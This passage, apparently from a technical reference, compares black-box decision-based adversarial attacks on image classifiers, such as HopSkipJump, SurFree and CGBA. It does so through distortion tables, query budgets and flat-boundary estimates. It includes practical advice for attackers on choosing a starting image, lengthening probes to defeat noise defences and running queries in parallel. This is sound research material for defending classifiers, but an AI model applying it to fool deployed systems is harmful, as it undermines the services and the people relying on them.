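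The table shows each rule applied to the failing example, with $a = 0.1$ and 100 probes in 150,528 dimensions. For TtBA, we assume that the mixed direction is $u + kv$.

| Attack | Angle from $u$ | Change in distance |
|---|---|---|
| GeoDA | 90° | +386% |
| HopSkipJump, first iteration | 45° | +17% |
| TtBA | 16° | −1.8% |
| Tangent attack, first iteration | 7.2° | −1.8% |
| CGBA-H | 11.3° | −2.0% |
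| CGBA | 11.6° | −2.0% |

The best choice of angle turns a loss into a 2% gain. To gain more, the attacker needs a larger $b$.

### An estimate compared with a series of trials

When the attacker turns by the best angle, the new value of $a$ satisfies

$$a_{\text{new}}^2 = a^2 + b^2 ,$$

so every update can be measured by what it adds to $a^2$. Let $n$ be the number of dimensions from which the attacker draws directions. As in the earlier comparison with SurFree's coordinate steps, a batch of $B$ probes adds about $(2/\pi)B/n$ if $B$ is much smaller than $n$, and $K$ random trials add about $K/n$, so 100 probes are worth about 64 trials.

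Suppose two attackers work in a subspace of 9,408 dimensions, where the closest adversarial image is at distance 1 and the starting point is at distance 30. The first attacker uses 100 probes and 20 search queries per update. The second tries random directions, using ten queries for each. Suppose both always find the best angle.

| Queries | Distance with estimates | Distance with random trials |
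|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 100 | 30 | 21.4 |
| 120 | 11.3 | 20.5 |
| 240 | 8.3 | 16.5 |
| 960 | 4.3 | 9.4 |

The trials are ahead during the first batch. Once the first update is complete, the estimating attacker moves ahead and stays ahead through every later plateau. Even at six queries per trial, the minimum for a failed direction in SurFree, the trials would only reach 17.6 after 120 queries. They would keep up only if each took fewer than 1.9 queries.

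The first plateau can therefore explain a SurFree lead over the first hundred queries or so, but a lead that lasts to several hundred or a thousand must have a cause outside this comparison. On a flat boundary, the extra directions that Maho and colleagues hoped to gain help less than the gradient estimates they replace.

### What could give SurFree its lead

The choice of subspace is one possible explanation. In the example, both attackers drew from the same 9,408 dimensions, whereas HopSkipJump normally draws from all the pixels. If the estimating attacker has to work in all 150,528 dimensions, the first HopSkipJump update reduces the distance from 30 to only 26, while the twelve trials in the subspace reach 20.5. The example favors this explanation because it assumes that the small subspace contains the whole normal, and the subspaces that Maho and colleagues tested were larger, keeping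 a quarter or half of the dimensions. The choice of subspace also cannot explain the gap for GeoDA and QEBA, whose low-frequency versions already draw from a subspace.

Reza and colleagues tested SurFree and CGBA on the same 100 images, using subspaces of different sizes. With a sixteenth of the dimensions, CGBA's median distortion at 1,000 queries was 5.29 and SurFree's was 9.88, close to the factor of two that the flat model predicts. With 56% of the dimensions, SurFree's was lower, at 8.93 compared with 10.49. The model predicts the same factor of two in CGBA's favour for both subspaces, so SurFree has some advantage in the larger one that the model doesn't capture.

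This may be because SurFree shapes its directions to favour the photograph's strongest frequencies, which are usually the low ones. If Reza and colleagues left this feature on, SurFree was in effect already using a smaller space, and reducing the nominal space would change little. SurFree's distortion did stay between 8.4 and 10.4 across all five sizes they tried.

Tight binary searches are a second possible cause. If the search adds $S$ queries to each update with a batch of $B$, an estimating attacker does as well as random trials that take $\tfrac{\pi}{2}(1 + S/B)$ queries each. For HopSkipJump, with $S = 27$, this is 2.0 queries when the batch is 100 but 5.8 when it is 10. SurFree's trials take between 6 and 11, so the searches could remove most of the advantage of estimation when batches are very small, but not at the default size.

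The step angle matters most for GeoDA. For HopSkipJump, it matters when the run starts close to the original image. When the run starts far from it, HopSkipJump's fixed angles are nearly as good as the best ones, so they cannot explain much of the stall in distortion.

The effect of curvature is harder to quantify, but of the model's predictions, the large gain from an estimate is the one a curved boundary is most likely to reduce. To get from distance 30 to 11.3 in one update, the attacker turns by 68 degrees and moves the boundary point by about 28 units. This works only if the boundary is nearly flat over almost the whole original distance. A typical random trial turns by 17 degrees at first and moves the boundary point by only about 9 units.

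Trials can also use fewer queries than SurFree's, as Wang and colleagues showed with ADBA and Rossi with DeltaBound. With Rossi's query counts and the best possible acceptance threshold, DeltaBound needs four to six queries for each $1/n$ added to $a^2$ (own calculation for normally distributed components). That is fewer than most of SurFree's trials need, but still two to three times as many as estimation needs for the same gain.

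One-query trials can do much better when the candidate directions are not random. In targeted attacks, Reza and colleagues use up to 50 pictures of the target class to choose a starting direction. The attacker tests each picture's direction with one query at the best distance so far, and runs a binary search only if the result is adversarial. With one picture, the starting distance was about 85 after some 20 queries. Using 50 pictures took about 110 more queries and lowered the distance by over 30. Differences between photographs are large and far from random, so the average of $1/n$ per direction does not apply to them.

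Reza and colleagues say that CGBA's results "refute" the claim that skipping the estimate makes an attack more efficient. The results do show that an estimating attack can beat SurFree, including at 1,000 queries on ImageNet with the default settings. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the estimate, because CGBA also differs from SurFree in its subspace and in how it draws directions within it. A cleaner test would run CGBA twice in the same subspace, once with the estimated normal and once with a random direction in its place, and spend the queries this saves on trying more directions.

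## Which attack reaches the smaller distortion, and at what budget

On a flat boundary, an attack that estimates the normal overtakes random trials as soon as its first batch is complete, after 120 queries in the example above. On real classifiers, the timing varies between tests. In some, the estimating attack is already ahead at the smallest budget reported, while in others SurFree still leads after 20,000 queries. The figures below are ℓ2 distances on 224 by 224 colour images from ImageNet, unless stated otherwise.

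### HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack

Avoiding gradient estimation does not by itself give an attack smaller distortion. The Boundary Attack makes no estimate, and it left much larger distortion than HopSkipJump in the 2019 paper that introduced HopSkipJump. The tests used a ResNet-50 classifier and 100 images, and every untargeted attack started from the original image blended with random noise. The table gives the median distortion.

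| Queries | Boundary Attack | OPT | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 | 33.60 | 9.75 |
| 5,000 | 31.95 | 13.91 | 2.30 |
| 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 |

The same tests covered three other datasets, targeted attacks and the ℓ∞ norm. HopSkipJump had the smallest median distortion in all 72 comparisons, by my count. On MNIST, the Boundary Attack's median was nearly as small by 20,000 queries, at 1.50 compared with 1.48 for HopSkipJump.

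OPT also estimates a gradient, yet at 20,000 queries its distortion was nearly twice that of the Boundary Attack. OPT needs a binary search for each direction it compares, whereas HopSkipJump needs one query per direction. A gradient estimate therefore has to use few queries as well as be informative.

### SurFree's lead at small budgets

In 2020, Maho and colleagues compared SurFree with three attacks that estimate gradients. They tested the attacks on ResNet-18 with 350 images and started every attack on a given image from the same adversarial example. The table shows the share of images on which each attack reduced the distortion to a given limit.

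| Queries | Limit | HopSkipJump | GeoDA | QEBA | SurFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30 | 56% | 79% | 71% | 90% |
| 500 | 10 | 13% | 25% | 32% | 44% |
| 500 | 5 | 7% | 14% | 17% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 88% | 93% | 88% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 23% | 52% | 46% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 9% | 21% | 30% | 31% |
| 2,000 | 30 | 98% | 96% | 97% | 99% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 40% | 70% | 69% | 73% |
| 2,000 | 5 | 13% | 39% | 47% | 50% |

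SurFree came first in every row, but its lead shrank as the query budget grew. At a distortion limit of 10, it was 12 percentage points ahead of the next attack after 500 queries, 5 points ahead after 1,000 and 3 points ahead after 2,000. At the strictest limit, it led QEBA by one point at 1,000 queries, a difference of three or four images.

At that budget, SurFree's main strength was avoiding very poor results. Its distortion was still above 30 on 4% of the images, compared with 12% for QEBA. The curves in the same paper show mean distortion, which a few such images can dominate. SurFree's mean fell fastest over the first 750 queries, and QEBA's dropped below it at around 3,750. QEBA's median might well have dropped below SurFree's earlier.

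At 10,000 queries, the mean distortion was 2.09 for QEBA, 2.72 for SurFree, 3.48 for HopSkipJump with a first batch of 10, and 4.63 for GeoDA. HopSkipJump and GeoDA, two of the three attacks that estimate gradients, still had higher mean distortion than SurFree at ten times the budget SurFree was designed for.

The four attacks searched different spaces. HopSkipJump drew its probes from all the pixels, QEBA from a quarter of the whole-image frequencies and GeoDA from 5,625 of them, while SurFree used half of the frequencies from 8 by 8 blocks. When Maho and colleagues gave SurFree whole-image frequencies instead, it led for only about 800 queries. The block transform therefore seems to explain most of SurFree's lead between 800 and 3,750 queries.

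Dimension reduction cannot fully explain SurFree's lead, because SurFree also led on MNIST up to about 5,000 queries, and there the attacks worked directly on pixels. MNIST images have only 784 dimensions, so SurFree can try a substantial share of all the directions within that budget.

### CGBA's tests on four networks

In the broadest comparison, Reza and colleagues attacked four networks in 2023, using 1,000 images for each network and the same random start for every attack. The median distortions in the untargeted tests on ResNet-50 were as follows.

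| Attack | 1,000 queries | 2,500 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 13.42 | 6.46 | 3.76 | 1.79 |
| GeoDA | 8.41 | 4.72 | 3.54 | 2.20 |
| SurFree | 8.44 | 4.42 | 2.65 | 0.97 |
| Triangle Attack | 6.26 | 5.58 | 5.39 | 4.73 |
| CGBA | 6.03 | 2.55 | 1.44 | 0.59 |
| CGBA-H | 5.78 | 2.67 | 1.51 | 0.62 |

Either CGBA or CGBA-H, which both estimate the normal, had the smallest distortion at every budget. The closest competitor at 1,000 queries was the Triangle Attack, which doesn't estimate the normal. It beat CGBA on the vision transformer, with a distortion of 8.86 compared with 10.62, and on ResNet-101 by less than 1%. CGBA-H had a smaller distortion than either, at 8.35 on the transformer and 7.19 on ResNet-101. By 2,500 queries, CGBA's distortion on the transformer was 3.53, half that of the Triangle Attack.

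The Triangle Attack then almost stopped improving. On ResNet-50 its median distortion fell by only 24% between 1,000 and 20,000 queries, while CGBA's fell by 90%. The Triangle Attack seems to have reached a floor, or come close to one. It normally works in a low-frequency subspace, which could cause a floor, but it also stalled on CIFAR-10, where Reza and colleagues ran the attacks in the full image space. Its final distortion on one network there was 0.406, about three times that of the other leading attacks.

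At 1,000 queries GeoDA, which estimates the normal, was ahead of SurFree on three of the four networks, sometimes only slightly. By 5,000 queries SurFree was ahead on all four. This order is the opposite of the one usually expected. GeoDA probably lost its lead partly because it discards its earlier estimates and partly because its subspace contains only about 4% of the dimensions, which helps early but limits how far it can reduce the distortion.

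In these tests, SurFree had a smaller median distortion than HopSkipJump on all four networks at all seven query budgets. On ResNet-50, it needed fewer than 10,000 queries to reach HopSkipJump's final median of 1.79. HopSkipJump searched raw pixels, so we can't tell from these tests whether its larger distortion came from its gradient estimate or from the larger search space.

### Whether CGBA refutes SurFree

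Reza and colleagues claim to refute SurFree, citing results such as those for ResNet-50, where CGBA's median distortion at 1,000 queries was 29% below SurFree's. But the two attacks differ in more than gradient estimation. CGBA drew its directions from a sixteenth of the dimensions, while SurFree used a quarter. CGBA's batch sizes and search rule also differ from those of HopSkipJump and GeoDA.

Their CIFAR-10 tests remove one of these differences, because all the attacks worked in the full space. The table gives medians over 1,000 images for two networks, PreActResNet-18 and the wider WRN-40.

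| Network | Queries | HopSkipJump | SurFree | CGBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 1,000 | 0.531 | 0.428 | 0.409 |
| PreActResNet-18 | 2,500 | 0.279 | 0.270 | 0.237 |
| PreActResNet-18 | 5,000 | 0.203 | 0.204 | 0.184 |
| PreActResNet-18 | 20,000 | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.135 |
| WRN-40 | 1,000 | 0.739 | 0.493 | 0.498 |
| WRN-40 | 2,500 | 0.336 | 0.262 | 0.245 |
| WRN-40 | 5,000 | 0.206 | 0.187 | 0.167 |
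| WRN-40 | 20,000 | 0.123 | 0.119 | 0.115 |

At 1,000 queries, CGBA's distortion was 4% smaller than SurFree's on one network and 1% larger on the other. Its advantage grew to around 10% at 5,000 queries, then shrank as all the attacks converged. Under the flat-boundary model, CGBA's distortion should be about half of SurFree's at 1,000 queries on images of this size (own calculation). The measured distortions were nearly equal, so on real boundaries either gradient estimates reduce distortion less than the model predicts or SurFree's trials reduce it more.

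The table also helps to explain SurFree's lead over HopSkipJump. At 1,000 queries, SurFree's distortion was 19% lower on one network and 33% lower on the other. Both attacks searched the full space, so a better subspace cannot be the reason. HopSkipJump's long first batches and fixed step angle remain possible causes, and CGBA, which has neither, reached roughly the same distortion as SurFree.

An ablation on 100 ImageNet images shows the same pattern. With 56% of the dimensions, SurFree had the smaller median distortion at 1,000 queries, as the last section described, but by 2,500 queries CGBA's was smaller, at 4.09 compared with 4.79. Reza and colleagues nevertheless write that CGBA did significantly better in all cases. Their SurFree figures for a quarter of the dimensions exactly match those from the main test on 1,000 images. Somebody probably copied that row from the main test, in which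 case it does not belong in the 100-image comparison.

The ablation also shows that small subspaces can leave a larger distortion at high budgets, which is hard to see in GeoDA's and ARS-OPT's results. At 1,000 queries, CGBA reached a distortion of 4.81 with 0.7% of the dimensions and 5.29 with a sixteenth. At 10,000 queries, the smaller subspace gave the worse result, 1.41 compared with 0.88. The best subspace therefore depends on the budget, and a comparison that fixes one subspace for all budgets can favour either attack.

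### The first thousand queries

SurFree's clearest lead was in the first few hundred queries, but the CGBA tables begin at 1,000. In the same paper, Reza and colleagues also report the area under each curve of median distortion up to 20,000 queries, which provides some indirect evidence about smaller budgets. Subtracting the area over the tabulated budgets leaves the area for the first 1,000 queries, and dividing that by 1,000 gives the average distortion over those queries.

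We calculated the averages in the next table ourselves, assuming that distortion follows a power law between each pair of tabulated budgets, so they are only approximate.

| Network | CGBA, average to 1,000 | SurFree, average to 1,000 | CGBA at 1,000 | SurFree at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 14 | 15 | 6.03 | 8.44 |
| VGG-16 | 10 | 11 | 3.99 | 6.01 |
| ResNet-101 | 18 | 20 | 7.89 | 10.47 |
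| Vision transformer | 32 | 31 | 10.62 | 14.96 |

CGBA's distortion at 1,000 queries was 25% to 34% lower than SurFree's, but its average over the preceding queries was at most about 12% lower, so most of its advantage appeared late in the first 1,000 queries. On the vision transformer, SurFree had a slightly lower average, although its distortion at 1,000 queries was much higher. If the interpolation is accurate enough, SurFree must have had the lower distortion for some of those queries.

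This is what the flat-boundary model predicts in outline, with trials ahead until the first updates are complete. It also means that an attacker with 200 or 300 queries cannot rely on CGBA's published advantage at 1,000. (One printed area, GeoDA's on ResNet-50, implies an average distortion of about 70 over the first 1,000 queries, compared with 12 to 36 on the other networks. It is probably a misprint.)

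The ablation suggested in the last section replaces CGBA's estimate with a random direction. Both versions should use the same network, images, starting points, subspace and search rule. The experiment would need to cover several batch sizes, because a batch that suits 10,000 queries may be much too large for 300. Recording the distortion after every query would show any query count at which one version overtakes the other, and comparing the versions image by image would keep a few difficult images from deciding the result.

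### When the lead changes

The tests so far do not show a single query budget at which one attack overtakes another. The next table lists the untargeted cases in which the lead changed.

| Test | Ahead at first | Overtaken by | Budget at the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, mean | SurFree | QEBA | About 3,750 |
| ResNet-18, mean, whole-image frequencies | SurFree | An estimating attack | About 800 |
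| MNIST, mean | SurFree | An estimating attack | About 5,000 |
| ImageNet, median, 56% of dimensions | SurFree | CGBA | 1,000 to 2,500 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-40, median | SurFree | CGBA | 1,000 to 2,500 |
| Vision transformer, median | Triangle Attack | CGBA | 1,000 to 2,500 |
| ResNet-50, median | GeoDA | SurFree | 1,000 to 2,500 |

Trial-based attacks could maintain a smaller distortion than older gradient-estimating attacks for several thousand queries. Any lead they had over CGBA at 1,000 queries was gone by 2,500. The two groups are not uniform, since in the last row the estimating attack led first.

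Distances from different papers are a poor basis for finding further crossovers, because results for the same attack can differ widely between papers. HopSkipJump's median distance on ResNet-50 at 1,000 queries was 9.75 in the 2019 tests and 13.42 in those of Reza and colleagues. At 20,000 queries, the medians were 0.84 and 1.79. Comparing the 2019 figure with the 2023 figure of 0.97 for SurFree would suggest that HopSkipJump reaches the smaller distortion at 20,000 queries, but the direct comparison puts SurFree well ahead.

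The choice of images may explain part of the difference, since the 2019 tests drew 100 images from only ten classes. Settings and code may explain the rest. A baseline can also perform badly for reasons unrelated to its method. On CIFAR-10, Reza and colleagues measured a median distortion of 1.116 for GeoDA after 20,000 queries, about eight times that of HopSkipJump. With a last batch of the usual size, the flat-boundary formula predicts a distortion for GeoDA of only 1.4 times the shortest distance (own calculation). Strong curvature could explain part of the gap, but an unsuitable setting seems more likely.

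### Independent runs

Zheng and colleagues ran 13 decision-based attacks in a single codebase, which removes many implementation differences. They did not include SurFree or CGBA, so their results cannot settle that dispute. To test how stable such rankings are, they repeated the evaluation on five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images, with one image per class in each set. Success rates and query counts barely changed, and the ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

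Individual images varied far more. Some resisted every attack or needed very many queries, and Zheng and colleagues found that these images lay far from the decision boundary. A test on 50 or 100 images is therefore less reliable. If images are drawn independently, the random error of a mean over 100 images is about three times that of a mean over 1,000 (own calculation).

CISA, which combines a surrogate model with answers from the target, performed best on ResNet-50 in all four combinations of goal and norm. Its distortion also fell most sharply at small query counts. This agrees with the results for SQBA and PARS-OPT, where a suitable surrogate model made a larger difference than any refinement to the search. An attacker who has such a model may gain more from it than from choosing correctly between estimates and trials.

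Zheng and colleagues found that RayS did best among the attacks they class as random search. They also found that, for untargeted ℓ∞ attacks, the random-search group needed fewer queries than the gradient-estimating group. The second finding has limited relevance here because they class GeoDA as random search and the Triangle Attack as gradient-estimating, while the definition used in this reference puts each in the other group.

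The curves for single attacks avoid this problem. With the ℓ∞ norm, the sign-flipping attacks RayS and SFA quickly reached a small error. QEBA and two relatives built on HopSkipJump's loop improved steadily, while OPT and Sign-OPT still had a large error after many queries. Neither group was uniformly better.

The query budget an attack needs also depends on the target network. Zheng and colleagues found that attacks generally needed more queries to reach a given success rate against a vision transformer and ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, than against ResNet-50 and VGG-19. In the CGBA tests, untargeted distortion at 1,000 queries was largest on the transformer. By 5,000 queries, CGBA's median distortion on the transformer had fallen to 1.83, almost the same as on ResNet-101. Results on ResNets alone may therefore overstate how well small budgets work against newer networks.

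### The norm, and the attacks of 2025 and 2026

Attack designers have taken different approaches for the two norms. For ℓ∞, the recent improvements come from attacks that don't estimate the gradient separately. ADBA needed an average of 686 queries to reach an ℓ∞ distance of 0.05 on ResNet-50. In the 2019 tests, HopSkipJump's median ℓ∞ distance on ResNet-50 was 0.057 after 1,000 queries. The two results use different images and statistics, so the comparison is only a rough indication that sign flips have the advantage.

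In 2026, DPAttack improved on ADBA, and GuidedRay improved on RayS in targeted attacks. These comparisons are mostly between attacks that test candidates, so they show that testing candidates now takes fewer queries, but not that estimating the gradient would have done worse.

Sign-flipping suits ℓ∞ because, on a flat boundary, the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation changes every value by the same amount, so only the signs of the gradient matter. An attack that flips signs searches directly among perturbations of this form. HopSkipJump's ℓ∞ version estimates a full gradient vector, then keeps only its signs.

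For ℓ2, recent attacks such as TtBA and ARS-OPT have returned to gradient estimation. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, which introduced ARS-OPT and PARS-OPT, claims better query efficiency than 13 earlier attacks on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The claim covers the two attacks together, and PARS-OPT uses a surrogate model, which SurFree and CGBA do not.

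In the Inception-v4 tests described earlier, ARS-OPT's mean distortion was still 46.6 after 2,000 queries, so this budget is still tight for an ℓ2 attack in the full space, even with momentum. At the same budget, the subspace and the surrogate model each reduced distortion by more than CGBA's advantage over SurFree on ResNet-50 in 2023.

### Targeted goals and curved boundaries

With a target class, every attack starts much farther from the original image and progresses more slowly. For the targeted attack that makes no separate normal estimate, Reza and colleagues (2023) tested AHA (2021), which draws its random trials around an average of its earlier queries. The table gives medians for 1,000 pairs of images on ResNet-50.

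| Queries | HopSkipJump | AHA | CGBA | CGBA-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 64.27 | 56.55 | 78.99 | 56.01 |
| 5,000 | 34.58 | 23.04 | 41.71 | 21.83 |
| 10,000 | 17.68 | 11.46 | 17.26 | 9.47 |
| 20,000 | 7.99 | 8.23 | 5.38 | 4.03 |

AHA and CGBA-H reached almost the same distortion at 1,000 queries, but CGBA-H reached smaller distortions at larger budgets. HopSkipJump's distortion fell below AHA's between 15,000 and 20,000 queries on ResNet-50 and VGG-16, but was still larger at 20,000 on ResNet-101 and the transformer. AHA searched a subspace with a sixteenth of the dimensions HopSkipJump searched, which again complicates the comparison.

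A smaller test on 100 pairs used subspaces of equal size for AHA and CGBA-H, although AHA's was spatial and CGBA-H's contained low frequencies. At 1,000 queries, the two attacks' distortions were within about 4% of each other for all five subspace sizes. At 5,000 queries, CGBA-H had the smaller distortion at every size, by between 1% and 21%. In the smallest subspace, the distortions were still nearly equal at 10,000 queries, at 15.94 and 15.87. Gradient estimation therefore began to help somewhere between 1,000 and 5,000 queries in most of these tests, but gave practically no benefit in a very small subspace.

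AHA is also the clearest example of an attack whose distortion stops falling even with more queries. In targeted attacks on a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, its median distortion was 1.053 at both 7,500 and 20,000 queries, while HopSkipJump's fell from 0.337 to 0.252. Both attacks could search the full image space, so a restricted subspace is unlikely to be the cause.

The search rule mattered more in targeted attacks than in untargeted ones. CGBA and CGBA-H use the same kind of gradient estimate, but at 1,000 queries on ResNet-50, CGBA was 41% farther from the original image than CGBA-H. CGBA also had larger distortion than HopSkipJump until close to 10,000 queries. Reza and colleagues attribute this to the narrow, sharply curved regions of the target class, which CGBA's semicircular search handles poorly. They suggest that the boundary looks flatter from the original image once the attack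 gets closer, which would explain why CGBA recovers at large budgets.

Flatness may also explain why both versions of CGBA had clearly lower untargeted distortion curves than the other attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, tested with 200 images. Reza and colleagues point out that adversarial training makes boundaries flatter, which should help a search guided by the normal. Measurements by Paiton and colleagues support the claim that boundaries become flatter, but the benefit to the search remains untested because the ResNet-50 experiment did not vary curvature separately.

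The starting image can matter more than either choice. In targeted attacks with a random start, HopSkipJump used 1,000 queries to reduce the median distortion from about 85 to 64. Choosing the start from 50 target pictures, as described earlier, reduced it more for about 110 extra queries. GuidedRay's starting directions had a similar effect for ℓ∞. An attacker with 1,000 queries and a target class should therefore use some of them to find a good starting image before choosing how to refine it.

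### Noisy answers

Published comparisons usually assume that a classifier always gives the same label for the same image. Noisy labels harm HopSkipJump mainly through its binary searches. PopSkipJump avoided most of this harm on MNIST by using a noise-tolerant search.

An attack based on trials may also accept a new image after a single wrong answer. SurFree submits six images before rejecting a direction. If each has a 5% chance of a wrong "adversarial" label, about a quarter of useless directions will produce at least one such label (own calculation, assuming independent errors). The attacker then continues from an image that does not fool the classifier. Repeating the query before accepting an image uses one extra query per success and reduces this risk, but only if the service draws a new error each time.

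A defender can also add a little random noise to every submitted image, for example with a standard deviation of 0.001 per value, a quarter of one grey level. At a distance of 10, HopSkipJump's probes, at their published size, move only about 0.0000002 along the normal, so the noise determines nearly every answer and reduces the cosine of the estimate by a factor of about 6,000. CGBA's probes move about 0.0002 and would keep a fifth of the cosine, so recovering the loss would take about 25 times as many queries (own derivation, assuming normally distributed noise and a flat boundary).

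Longer probes solve most of this problem. Moving 0.01 along the normal would make the same noise almost irrelevant, and experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that long probes do little harm, at least on small images.

Trials are robust to the noise early in a run but not later. Suppose the attacker draws random directions from a 9,408-dimensional subspace that contains the whole normal, and the closest adversarial image is at distance 1. When the current image is at distance 30, the best candidate along a typical direction lies about 0.024 inside the adversarial region, a margin much larger than the noise. At distance 3 the margin is only 0.00024, a quarter of the noise (own derivation for small angles). The attacker cannot increase this margin, whereas an attacker that estimates the gradient can lengthen its probes, so estimates should work better than trials against a noisy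 classifier as the distortion becomes small.

### Parallel queries

A query count doesn't show which queries can run at the same time and which must wait for an earlier answer. For 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump takes 166 rounds of sending images and waiting for answers, as calculated earlier. CGBA takes about 230 (own calculation) because it uses smaller batches and searches more often. SurFree as published sends each query only after receiving the previous answer, so it takes 1,000 rounds.

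If each round takes one second, HopSkipJump takes about three minutes and SurFree about seventeen. An attacker limited by time could therefore complete several HopSkipJump runs, or one with a much larger budget, during one SurFree run.

SurFree could use parallel queries better than its published version does. If the attacker sent all six sign tests for a direction together, a failed direction would take one round and a successful one about six, assuming five search steps per success. At that rate, 1,000 queries would take roughly 170 to 550 rounds, depending on how many directions succeed (own calculation). The attacker would waste some queries that the published version avoids by stopping the tests at the first success.

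If the attacker tests many directions at once, all the candidates start from the same boundary point, so the attacker cannot use one success to improve the next test. To benefit from more than the best candidate, the attacker has to combine the successful directions into one step. The trials then become an estimation batch with longer probes, and the distortion again cannot fall until all the answers have arrived.
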